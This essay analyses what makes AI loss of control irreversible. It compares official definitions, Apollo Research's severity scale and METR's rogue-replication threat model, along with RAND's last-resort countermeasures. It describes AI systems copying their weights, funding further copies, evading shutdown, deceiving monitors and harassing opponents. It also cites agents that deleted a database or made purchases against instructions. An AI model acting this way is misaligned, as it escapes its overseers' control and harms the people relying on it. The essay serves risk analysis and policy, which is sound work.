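# Kinds of irreversibility in AI takeover scenarios

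## What it means for a loss of control to be irreversible

In writing on AI safety, a loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. A takeover scenario describes how AI systems might gain the power that humans held, whether by force, by stealth or by gradual transfer. These scenarios usually include a step after which, according to the writer, nobody can undo the change. Writers mean different things by this, and what people could do about the danger depends on which meaning they intend.

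Suppose a data centre runs a single AI model and has a breaker that cuts its power. If the model writes advertising copy, throwing the breaker stops it, and a few advertisements go out late. If the model instead schedules operating theatres, checks prescriptions and balances the regional power grid, and the staff who used to do this by hand have left, the breaker still stops the model, but throwing it may kill people. In a third case, nothing important depends on the model, but a copy of its weights sits on machines in another country. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. In this case, throwing the breaker shuts down the data centre, but the model keeps running elsewhere.

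A working off switch is weak evidence that a loss of control could be reversed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, discusses two factors that complicate shutdown. The first is "criticality", the importance of the systems an AI interacts with, such as energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms. The second is persistence, which the report lists among the capabilities that a loss of control would require. The AI would have to keep operating despite attempts to shut it down, for instance by copying its code and weights to new hardware or by deterring the people who try to regain control.

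### The official definitions

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". A year later, Bengio and colleagues kept the first part of this definition but changed the second to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

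The two definitions set different tests, because whether a path is clear depends on what people know. A rogue AI, meaning one that acts against its operators' intentions and outside their control, might have an easily exploited weakness that nobody has found yet. The 2025 definition would cover this case because there would be no clear path to regaining control, even though doing so would be neither impossible nor, once someone found the weakness, extremely costly. If instead everyone knows that shutting down every large data centre in the world would end the problem, the path is clear but extremely costly. That case meets the 2026 test and arguably fails the 2025 one. The 2026 definition also sets no threshold between "costly" and "extremely costly", so two people could agree on all the facts of a case and disagree about whether control was lost.

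The older wording still appears in the 2026 report's own glossary and in the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities from a scientific meeting in May 2026.

European regulators use a broader definition. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to a statement by its chairs, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the code is a voluntary tool that developers of the most advanced models can use to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its definition doesn't specify how long the loss must last, so it would cover operators who lost this ability for an afternoon and then regained it.

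Elsewhere, the Code lists irreversibility among the characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic. There it means persistent changes that are permanent or take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy. It is one of six contributing characteristics, along with others such as speed and reach, and is not on the Code's list of essential ones. The word also appears in the incident-reporting rules, which give a developer two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. Unlike a death, the loss of a substation can usually be reversed, so "irreversible" in that rule presumably means something weaker than it does in a scenario where human control ends.

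Much of the difference comes from the documents' purposes. A reporting rule has to catch trouble while somebody can still correct it, so a rule that covered only permanent losses of control would be of little use. California's Senate Bill 53 likewise counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must identify, respond to and report. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, describe both laws in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). They searched the AI literature and other safety-critical industries for a common definition that people could act on, found none, and proposed grading cases by severity and persistence instead.

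The definitions also differ in which routes to a loss of control they include. In an active loss of control, AI systems undermine human oversight, for example by deceiving the people who monitor them or disabling the monitoring. In a passive one, people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes this delegation to competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions. A footnote in the 2026 safety report limits its section on loss of control to the active kind and says that a chapter on human autonomy partly covers over-reliance. The Singapore Consensus, which has the same first author, covers both kinds and adds a third route, in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

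This distinction matters for irreversibility because an active loss of control involves an opponent that people may or may not be able to defeat, while a passive one may involve only dependence, such as hospitals that cannot run without an AI system. A reader who took the 2026 section to cover the whole subject would look for irreversibility mainly in the conflict with an opponent. The two kinds can also mix, since an AI system that wanted to avoid shutdown could make this less likely by becoming useful to many people.

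None of these definitions equates irreversibility with disaster. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that an irreversible loss of control of some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". Once thousands of hobbyists have downloaded a weak model's weights, nobody can recall the model, but it may do negligible harm. Gruetzemacher is more pessimistic about the cases he considers in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), an emergency response proposal that bases its whole classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". He grants that an irrecoverable loss of control need not end in extinction, but he expects it to lock in futures worse than people would have wanted, including, at the extreme, the complete marginalisation of humanity.

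### Four barriers to undoing it

"Impossible" covers several situations that call for different responses. At least four kinds of barrier can stand between people and the control they have lost:

- *Physical irreversibility*: nothing anyone could do, at any price, would restore what people have lost. Deaths are the plain case, and human extinction the extreme one.
- *Blocked reversal*: undoing the loss is physically possible, but an opponent is strong enough to defeat every attempt. The breaker is still on the wall, and the AI controls the machines that guard the building.
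- *Prohibitive cost*: undoing it is possible and nobody resists, but the price in lives or output deters those who would have to pay it. The data centre that runs the hospitals belongs here.
- *Political refusal*: people could bear the price, but those with the authority to act will not, or cannot agree to. Two governments each host a copy of the model, and each waits for the other to delete its copy first.

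No official body uses this division. It is a working tool for comparing takeover scenarios, and someone with another purpose might well divide the subject differently.

One can identify the barrier in a scenario by removing all the obstacles and restoring them one at a time. If people could not recover what they lost even when nobody resisted and neither money nor lives were scarce, the barrier is physical. If they could, but an opponent would defeat every attempt no matter how much they were prepared to sacrifice, the reversal is blocked. If some attempt would succeed, but the money or lives it required would deter the people who had to give them, the barrier is the sacrifice itself. If they could bear that sacrifice and still did nothing, the only remaining barrier is their refusal to act.

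A loss of control can be irreversible because an opponent prevents recovery or because recovery would do too much damage, but some cases fit both descriptions. For example, a government might be able to defeat a rogue AI only by destroying most of the world's chip factories. There is also no neutral way to tell whether the damage would truly be too great or officials would just rather not explain it to voters. Still, distinguishing the two obstacles exposes a common gap in takeover scenarios. A writer shows that shutting the system down would do terrible damage, and a few paragraphs later the characters *cannot* shut it down. Often the text doesn't explain what changed.

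In the third version of the data centre example, the breaker was useless because copies of the model also ran abroad. The machines abroad have breakers too, so if their owners are willing, a few telephone calls can reverse the loss. Reversal is blocked only if somebody, human or machine, hides the copies, defends them well enough to keep them running, or makes new ones faster than people can find the old ones.

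Refusal is the least stable of the four barriers, because political will can return after an election or an accident, while death and extinction are permanent. A scenario that rests on refusal therefore needs a reason why the will never returns, or returns too late. The usual reason is that another barrier has arisen by then. For example, officials might decline in spring to switch off a system on which little depends. By autumn hospitals need it, and a year later it has copies that nobody can locate. Reversal is now blocked, but officials could easily have switched the system off in the spring, and their reasons for not doing so had nothing to do with the strength of the AI.

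*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a partly similar list by starting from a definition of control. It argues that people who write about losing control seldom explain what control is, and defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It then considers how each part of that ability can fail. Whoever sets the goals may cease to exist. A group may be unable to come together to choose any goals, which is close to political refusal. Or it may lack requisite variety, a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A group facing a stronger opponent lacks this capacity.

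### What there is to undo, and who could undo it

When people ask whether a takeover is reversible, some may mean whether the AI's freedom to act can be taken away, others whether harm in progress can be stopped, and others whether damage already done can be repaired.

Suppose a rogue AI agent has got into a power grid's control systems and is causing blackouts. Engineers might stop the agent from acting by finding and wiping the machines it runs on, but someone would still have to restart the grid. Or they might end the blackouts first, by disconnecting the control systems from the network and running the substations by hand, while the agent remains at large elsewhere. This is a form of containment, which means measures that stop a rogue AI from operating or spreading without necessarily destroying it. In either case, the deaths of any patients during the blackouts would be irreversible.

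All the combinations are possible, so a statement like "they regained control" can be true and still leave out most of what matters. In the official definitions, "regaining control" refers mainly to the freedom to act. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard analysis method from engineering, reports the view that losing control is a harm in itself, alongside financial loss or loss of life. On that view, an agent that has escaped control has already harmed people, even if it has not yet damaged anything. By contrast, for a serious incident to count as resolved under the European Code, the developer must have taken measures against the remaining risk and rectified the harm "if possible". An incident can therefore be resolved with its damage unrepaired, which is unavoidable when people have died.

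The effects of an AI takeover can differ in what makes them hard to reverse. In a war with a rogue AI, the deaths are physically irreversible from the first day, while ending the AI's freedom to act may only be very difficult. Large numbers of deaths do not necessarily make the loss of human control permanent, since human societies have suffered such losses and continued to govern themselves. Extinction is the exception, because nobody would be left to regain control.

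Apart from that case, irreversibility is relative. A loss is irreversible for a particular actor, at a particular time and with particular means, if nothing that the actor can do from then on, with those means, would bring back what has gone. Change any of the three and the answer may change:

- *The actor.* The company that trained a model can delete its own copy and has no authority over a copy in a foreign data centre. The foreign government has.
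- *The time.* Before anyone has copied the weights, one breaker is enough. An hour later it may not be.
- *The means.* A hospital that has kept paper records and trained its staff to use them can lose its AI system for a week. A hospital without them pays for the same week in lives.

Physical irreversibility is the limiting case, in which no actor could reverse the loss of control by any means. Claims about other barriers are incomplete until they specify which actor cannot reverse the loss, and with what means. "Humanity can no longer stop it" specifies these poorly, since humanity has never acted as one agent with all its means pooled.

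Chin and colleagues argue that control comes in degrees and is relative to who is in control and at what level. A laboratory can lose control of one model while the state keeps the power to close the laboratory. They add that disruption alone can cause humans to lose control, even if no AI gains it. If a malfunctioning system wrecks the food supply, people lose control over something they care about, but the system does not rule them. Switching it off then restores control over the AI but does not restore the food supply.

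### The point of no return

The chance to prevent a loss of control may run out long before the loss happens. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people who predict when AI will take over should focus instead on the point of no return, which he described as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before any AI commands an army or gives anyone orders. He had practical decisions in mind, such as whether to spend several years on training that becomes useful only later. He credited the idea to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had advised focusing more on when people can still do something about a catastrophe than on when it happens.

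Kokotajlo gave three examples. In one, a superhuman AI agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals, other developers are about to build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. In another, many weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow things down. In the third, AI is good at very little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously.

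Nothing physically irreversible has happened by the point of no return in any of the three examples. In the second and third, the obstacle is political refusal. In the first, people fail to agree, and Kokotajlo also expects reversal to be blocked because he supposes that people could oppose the coming system only with an equally untrustworthy one of their own. So in his examples, the date he considers most important depends largely on what other people will not do.

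Some readers who replied to the post objected to the idea of a date. One of them compared it to asking when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball. A one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum (kilogram-metres per second) in every second of its fall. If only a net can stop it, and the net can hold up to *X* units, the point of no return comes *X*/9.8 seconds after the drop. The answer therefore depends on the net: one that holds 19.6 units gives two seconds, and one twice as strong gives four. The objector added that real influence over the future is far more complicated. It is lost gradually, and some of it was lost decades ago, when early computer scientists who saw the problem went on with other work. Machines would seize power on a particular day, but the day on which it became too late to stop them is a summary of many small losses, and where one puts it depends on one's assumptions.

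Kokotajlo had already conceded part of this. His post ends by allowing that control might be lost over several years, and that the loss might have begun long ago. In the discussion he replied that he had always meant a point of no return for a particular "we", measured against the influence that group has now, so the point by definition cannot lie in the past.

The objection seems right that there is no single date on which control is lost, at least when people lose influence slowly. But the more useful half of the argument still holds, which is that people can lose most of their power over an outcome well before the outcome is visible. There can also be a sharp point of no return if someone has specified the means of regaining control. If the plan is to cut the power to one building, that point comes when a copy of the weights leaves the building. If the plan is to persuade twenty governments,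 the odds of success may keep getting worse without ever reaching such a point.

### Questions to ask of a takeover scenario

The same two questions apply to any story in which humans lose control for good. The first is at which step undoing becomes impossible. The answer should be an event in the story, such as the copying of a file or the death of the last person who could run the grid by hand, and it should be clear whether the AI's freedom, the harm or the damage can no longer be undone. The second is which barrier prevents the undoing, and for whom. The events described should produce the barrier that the writer's conclusion needs.

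Takeover scenarios differ most in whether their conclusions still hold if recovery is possible but requires great sacrifice. Some people have made terrible sacrifices when they thought the alternative was worse, and others can reduce the sacrifice beforehand by keeping spare generators and staff who still know the manual procedure. If a scenario's conclusion depends on humans being unable to recover, it needs an explanation of why they neither make the sacrifice nor prepare. If the conclusion depends only on recovery being very painful, less explanation is needed, but "irreversible" is too strong a word for the outcome.

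## An attempt to rank scenarios by how hard they are to stop

A scale for how hard takeover scenarios are to stop would make them easier to compare. Apollo Research attempted one in November 2025, when it proposed grading cases by severity and persistence. Severity combines how many people an event affects and how badly, while persistence is how hard the event is to interrupt once it has begun. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected loss-of-control scenarios from the literature, estimated the cost of each in dollars, and plotted them by severity and persistence on a graph.

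The persistence axis uses the same dollar figure as the other axis, so a scenario's position shows only its estimated cost. Scenarios at the far end of the persistence axis are therefore not necessarily irreversible.

### From 130 works to twelve scenarios

The review covered 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, and 40 scenarios passed its three filters. One filter required a passage to explain how its outcome would come about, either as a story or as a detailed logical argument. Another required the passage to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, taken from the European Code of Practice, the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate. Whether a passage fit was a matter of judgment, since most of the works never use the phrase "loss of control".

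The third filter was concreteness. A scenario counted as concrete if the authors could put a price on its outcome, either by borrowing an existing estimate for a similar event or by making a rough calculation of their own. Only twelve of the forty scenarios passed. A scenario that explained in detail how people lose the ability to intervene would have failed if it left the economic result vague.

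The twelve scenarios come from eight works, two of which supplied three scenarios each, so they are a small base for general claims about what researchers worry about.

### The dollar scale

To fit a bank robbery and human extinction on one graph, Stix and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples:

score = 100 × log10(loss in dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

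The score is the base-10 logarithm of the loss in dollars, divided by about 14.74 and multiplied by 100. A loss of one dollar scores 0, a loss of $550 trillion scores 100, and every tenfold increase in the loss adds about 6.8 points. A loss of $1.4 billion, whose logarithm is about 9.15, scores about 62, and a loss of $624 billion scores about 80.

The marks at $1.4 billion and $550 trillion divide the graph into three degrees:

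- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. The authors' examples are a coding system that wiped a production database after someone had told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
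- *Strict loss of control* covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The lower mark comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided how large a loss makes an event a national one. Their threshold was $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. The lower mark is the $1 billion figure, adjusted for inflation. That choice is slightly odd because the study has AI systems blacking out power grids, which are physical infrastructure, but using the $100 million figure would not have moved any of the twelve scenarios into another category.

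For the upper mark, the paper reports finding no dollar definition of existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and describes its boundary as illustrative. The boundary lies just above the paper's estimate for human extinction, $543.5 trillion. That estimate is the average of the $600 trillion that the legal scholar Richard Posner calculated in 2004, valuing each life at $50,000, and the world's total wealth, which the bank UBS put at $487 trillion.

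Applying the formula to the authors' estimates gives these scores:

| Outcome | Scenarios | Estimated loss | Score on both axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4 | $543.5 trillion each | 100 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 | $14.4 trillion and $120 trillion | 89 and 96 |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | $2.26 trillion and $13.3 trillion | 84 and 89 |
| Economic disruption | 1 | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
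| War | 1 | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Human manipulation | 1 | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| Cybersecurity incident | 1 | $3 billion | 64 |

The four extinction scenarios are Strict and the other eight are Bounded. None is a Deviation, and the study infers that researchers don't use "loss of control" for events that cost less than $1.4 billion. The evidence for that is weaker than the graph suggests. In the manipulation scenario, an email assistant gradually makes people anxious and distrustful. The study estimated the loss from medical bills, assuming that one more American adult in a hundred would develop an anxiety disorder each year. If it had assumed one in five hundred, the loss would have been about $1.26 billion and the scenario would have counted as a Deviation. The study's main text also puts the least costly scenario at $30 billion, although its appendix gives far lower figures for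 two scenarios.

At the upper end, the logarithmic scale places outcomes close together even when they differ greatly in whether anyone could recover from them. The more expensive of the two pandemics kills between 25% and 35% of humanity. It scores about four and a half points below extinction, roughly the same gap as between the $1.4 billion mark and the email assistant. But more than five billion people would survive the pandemic, and they might regain control.

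### One estimate for two axes

Every scenario lies on the diagonal of the graph because Stix and colleagues copied its severity score to get its persistence score. They explain in a footnote that the scenarios they found include little information about how hard the events would be to interrupt, which makes it difficult to score persistence separately. They acknowledge that severity and persistence need not match in every case, but believe that they are "quasi-equivalent" for the twelve scenarios on the graph.

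They argue that money can measure persistence because an event that takes longer to stop has more time to do damage. They cite evidence that long blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises cost more than short ones. This is good reason to think that the longer of two blackouts will usually cost more, but it gives much less reason to infer from a blackout's higher cost that it is harder to stop than a theft.

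Two invented cases show how the ranking can go wrong. In the first, thousands of hobbyists have downloaded a weak model that nobody can recall. If it does only $10,000 of damage, it scores 27 on both axes. That makes it a Deviation, a category for events that are relatively easy to contain, even though nobody can contain this model.

Suppose an AI system blacks out most of the United States, and engineers end the blackout within a week by switching the system off and restarting the grid by hand. At the study's lower price for undelivered electricity, $10,000 per megawatt-hour, losing five-sixths of the country's electricity for a week costs roughly $624 billion, so the blackout scores 80 on both axes. The graph would therefore show it as far more persistent than the model that nobody can erase.

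The same thing happens to scenarios in the study. In one, taken from a 2022 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, an AI system hacks into other computers to run illicit copies of itself. The copies steal billions of dollars, and people who try to stop them find their bank accounts emptied and face constant online harassment. The study priced this at $3 billion, a cautious figure for the stolen money, and counted nothing for the copies or the harassment. As a result, this scenario has the lowest persistence score of the twelve, even though the AI has escaped, multiplied and begun to attack its opponents.

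Another scenario, by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, describes a security system that locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal because it has become embedded in firmware and backups. To estimate the cost, the authors calculated what Hurricane Sandy and Hurricane Maria would have cost if each had struck the whole United States, and took the midpoint. The comparison may be reasonable for closed ports and overwhelmed hospitals, but a hurricane ends without anyone having to remove it. The scenario's score therefore doesn't account for the system's resistance to removal, which is what makes the scenario hard to reverse.

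The scores often left out even the length of an event, although the argument for using money depended on it. For a story that ends in "decades of economic dislocation", the authors took the 15% fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression and applied it to a single year's output. They acknowledge that this is probably extremely conservative. If output stayed 15% lower for twenty years, the loss would be about $334 trillion and the score would rise from 90 to between 98 and 99.

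Later writers can easily mistake the three degrees for measurements of two separate things. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarises Bounded loss of control as "high severity and low persistence". No scenario on the graph could have that combination, because the method kept every scenario on the diagonal. Apollo also defines these events as difficult to contain.

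### Halting harm and repairing it

Measuring persistence separately would still have covered only part of what makes a loss irreversible. Stix and colleagues define persistence as how hard it is to prevent the AI system from taking further harmful actions and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. If doctors take a year to end an engineered pandemic, its persistence under this definition reflects how hard it was to stop over that year, however many people died.

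Strict loss of control is defined as harm so absolute that no later action would enable society to recover, which is a different test from being hard to stop. Extinction meets both tests, so the difference doesn't affect the classification of the four extinction scenarios. It would matter for a disaster that people could halt but from which civilisation never recovered. Such a disaster might be low on the persistence axis and still belong in the Strict category.

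A larger omission is human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer determine their own future. The study excludes it because its nature is too uncertain for the method used, and lists how to quantify it as a question for later research. Disempowerment is hard to put a dollar value on. If AI systems ran a booming economy in which humans had no say, the dollar loss might be zero or even negative, although humans might never regain control.

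Disempowerment is nevertheless in the graph, counted as extinction. Two of the four extinction scenarios come from arguments by Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith about humanity losing power. Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and adds that extinction is its most likely form. Carlsmith calls extinction one salient route to it. Assigning both scenarios the cost of extinction fits Dung's expectation, but it treats a wide class of outcomes as if they were all the most extreme one. In a footnote, the authors warn that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is so straightforward to calculate.

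### What the categories are for

The graph's numbered axes might suggest more precision than Stix and colleagues claim. They call the graph experimental, concede that money may not be the perfect proxy for severity, and suggest that others might use health or wellbeing instead. They also ask for research on scenarios in which severity and persistence do not rise together. Apollo's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp" and says it is meant to give policymakers a vocabulary. It is useful for that purpose, because an official who hears that an AI system has "escaped control" needs to know whether this means a deleted database or a threat to the whole population, and the three degrees give her words for the difference.

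The study's practical advice concerns where people deploy an AI system, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do, and this advice doesn't depend on the scores either. In a worked example, an email assistant has permission to archive messages but not to delete them, because its user might need a deleted message back.

They also expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control and only a trigger is missing. The trigger might be misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction. Since nobody can rule out both forever, they conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" and that people should assume a loss of control will eventually happen unless safeguards keep preventing it.

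How likely that is depends on whether the risk falls with each deployment. If each deployment carries an independent 1% risk, a hundred deployments carry a combined risk of about 63%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with every deployment, the total never reaches 2%. The paper gives reasons to doubt that the risk would fall so fast, such as competitive pressure to use AI in more critical places, but it doesn't estimate how fast the risk would fall.

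### Why the scenarios need separate readings

The paper groups the scenarios by outcome because most of them involve several mechanisms, often cascading, that proved largely impossible to separate consistently. This is a sensible simplification for a graph, but whether people can undo a loss of control depends on the mechanism. Four scenarios that end in extinction get the same price, even if in one the last chance to intervene was lost when an AI copied its weights, and in another when governments failed to agree on a shutdown. The paper comes close to this point in its footnote on extinction, which suggests that later research might record what happens immediately before it.

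Two of the twelve scenarios appear to be alternative endings to a single story by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell about an automated economy. In the better ending, people organise a shutdown and suffer decades of hardship, which scores 90. In the worse one, they die before they can mount a coordinated defence, which scores 100. The ten-point gap reflects the difference between a depression and human extinction. Readers need the story as well as the scores to learn that the outcome depended on whether people could act together in time, and what prevented them in the worse ending.

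## Model copies spread across the internet

Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of a scenario in which an AI system hacks into other people's computers to run copies of itself. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help, describes a fuller version in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes. A model obtains its own weights outside its developer's control, then pays for computing power to run more copies of itself, which pay for more computing power and run further copies. Eventually the copies are too numerous and widely spread for the authorities to shut them all down.

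The irreversible step is the last one, when people lose the power to end the AI's freedom to act. The copies may not have harmed anyone by then.

Copies of a model can also start spreading without the model breaking out of its laboratory. Kinniment and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a set of abilities that an AI system can use unaided, such as making money, installing its weights and supporting software on new machines, and improving itself. They deliberately left escape off the list because the AI might gain access to its weights through theft or a leak. A laboratory that is sure its model would never break out therefore still has to consider what the model could do on someone else's server.

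### The file and the machines that run it

It is very hard to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates five of them "almost impossible" to reverse. One of the five is developing a catastrophically dangerous model, even if the developer never releases it. The developer could delete the model, but copies might survive, because training a large model puts the weights on many chips and saves many more copies along the way. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a developer could keep a secret copy much more easily than an outsider could steal one. Barnett concludes that nobody yet knows how to verify that no copies remain.

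This argument is about whether deletion can be proved, and the last copy might really be gone even if nobody can prove it. A model that no longer exists cannot take over anything. Unprovable deletion directly produces distrust between people. For example, two rival governments would each suspect the other of keeping a copy.

Once a model's weights are public, there is no point in trying to delete them. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within two weeks, somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download, and they remained available despite Meta's requests to take copies down. Few people worry about LLaMA today, because far stronger models are now free to download.

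Weights also do nothing until somebody runs them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which includes tests of self-replication, counts a copy as a replica only if it is complete and works, with the weights, application code and software environment on another machine. That machine has to be capable, but it need not be a data centre. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it. He therefore thinks it would be far easier for governments to stop people training a dangerous model than to stop them using it afterwards.

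As in the data centre example, owners could switch off the machines in METR's story if they knew which ones held the copies and were willing to do so. The spread is therefore physically reversible, and it would last only if something kept people from finding the machines or cutting their power.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, argues that reliable replication could cause a permanent loss of control because shutting down servers would no longer work. Shutting down one server would certainly fail, but the loss would be permanent only if shutting down servers in large numbers also failed, a condition that writers on replication sometimes leave out. Whether it would fail depends on how quickly the AI can replace what it loses.

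### Copies that survive and copies that gain power

Malicious software can stay on computers for years after its makers abandon it. The Conficker worm began to spread among Windows computers in late 2008 and infected millions of them. Security researchers then took over the internet domains that infected machines contacted for instructions, and the worm's makers abandoned it. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten reported in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years later. Some governments had set up national centres to help clean infected computers, but these had made no visible difference.

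Nobody ever fully eradicated Conficker, but its makers still lost. A rogue AI would be harder to stop in some ways and easier in others. Conficker could not earn money, rent a server or think of a new plan when the old one failed, and the rogue AI METR describes can do all three. But Conficker was a small program that could run unnoticed on an old office computer. A frontier model needs some of the most powerful chips on sale, and their owner would probably notice that they were in use.

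Whether a population of copies grows or shrinks depends on how fast the copies multiply and how fast the authorities shut them down. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the running copies pay for 10% more copies every week, and that the authorities then find and shut down 20% of them. Each week multiplies the population by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so a million copies fall to about 1,300 within a year, even though four out of five escape each week. If the authorities find only 5% a week, the multiplier is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and the million becomes nearly ten million. METR's conclusion requires something like the second case, and evidence that individual copies are hard to find doesn't establish it.

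The calculation excludes copies that nobody is running. A copy stored on a drive makes no money and gives nobody a reason to look for it, but the process can start again if that copy gets access to money and a computer. In the first case, the authorities would have to keep watching for copies more or less indefinitely, as they do for ordinary malware.

A more serious worry is that a small population could become more powerful without growing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years at the slowest rate, a hidden cluster of 100 chips could train a model that would take 2,700 such chips today. A model good enough at AI research might find the improvements itself. This is the best reason for hunting down survivors that look harmless. It isn't decisive, because the people hunting them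 could use most of the same improvements and would presumably have far more chips.

### Last resorts against a dispersed AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, starts where METR's story ends. Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens both human wellbeing and the continuity of the US government. He examines three measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

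The most violent is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead detonated high above the Earth produces a burst of radiation that induces high voltages in wires and can burn out the electronics attached to them. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts. But each warhead's field exceeds three quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. As an extreme example, Vermeer supposes that a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would need a pulse that strong. That would take about 150 warheads, with time between detonations for the atmosphere to recover.

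Nobody knows how much of the AI's hardware an electromagnetic pulse would destroy, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting one off. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth, and large computing centres may be among the better shielded buildings. The power grid is more exposed. An attack might therefore do less harm to the AI than to the people fighting it, who would need electricity, telephones and computers. To other nuclear powers, the attack would look exactly like a first strike. Vermeer grants that the pulse could be viable if all his assumptions held, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that they would.

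The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. One approach is to target the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Vermeer considers this the more tractable target, because DNS relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. But many other machines keep their own copies of the root records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Vermeer also notes that DNS solves a human problem, and software that already has the numerical addresses doesn't need the names.

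The routing system, which finds paths for data between networks, would be harder to attack. The government would need to control nearly all the large backbone providers at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would be difficult because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Disabling the ten or twenty largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would carry some of the rest. Vermeer believes that nobody could disconnect the whole internet in time to matter.

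Even a successful shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise that work without the internet. They would also have lost much of what runs over it, including payments, traffic control, public safety systems and the controls of some critical infrastructure.

The third option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies and remove them. He considers these tools more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, and they would do less damage. But the hunter may need as much independence as the rogue AI to compete with it, and people may then lose control of the hunter too. The hunter would have a large advantage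 in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered machines whose defences it had to overcome.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable answer to a dispersed AI. He excluded cutting power to data centres and dividing up networks, because these are local measures. He also excluded anything that would need long negotiation with other governments. His finding is therefore only that one government, acting alone and unprepared, probably could not reverse the spread. He says that planning with other countries beforehand could make further options available.

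Vermeer's assumptions about the AI matter as much. He assumes that it can survive without human maintainers and may be clever enough to find its own routes through a damaged network. Reversal may well be impossible against such an AI. But a population of copies that relies on rented servers, and on customers or victims for income, would have to keep paying its bills. The shutdowns that Vermeer judges inadequate against the stronger AI might be enough to ruin it.

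### The price of being sure

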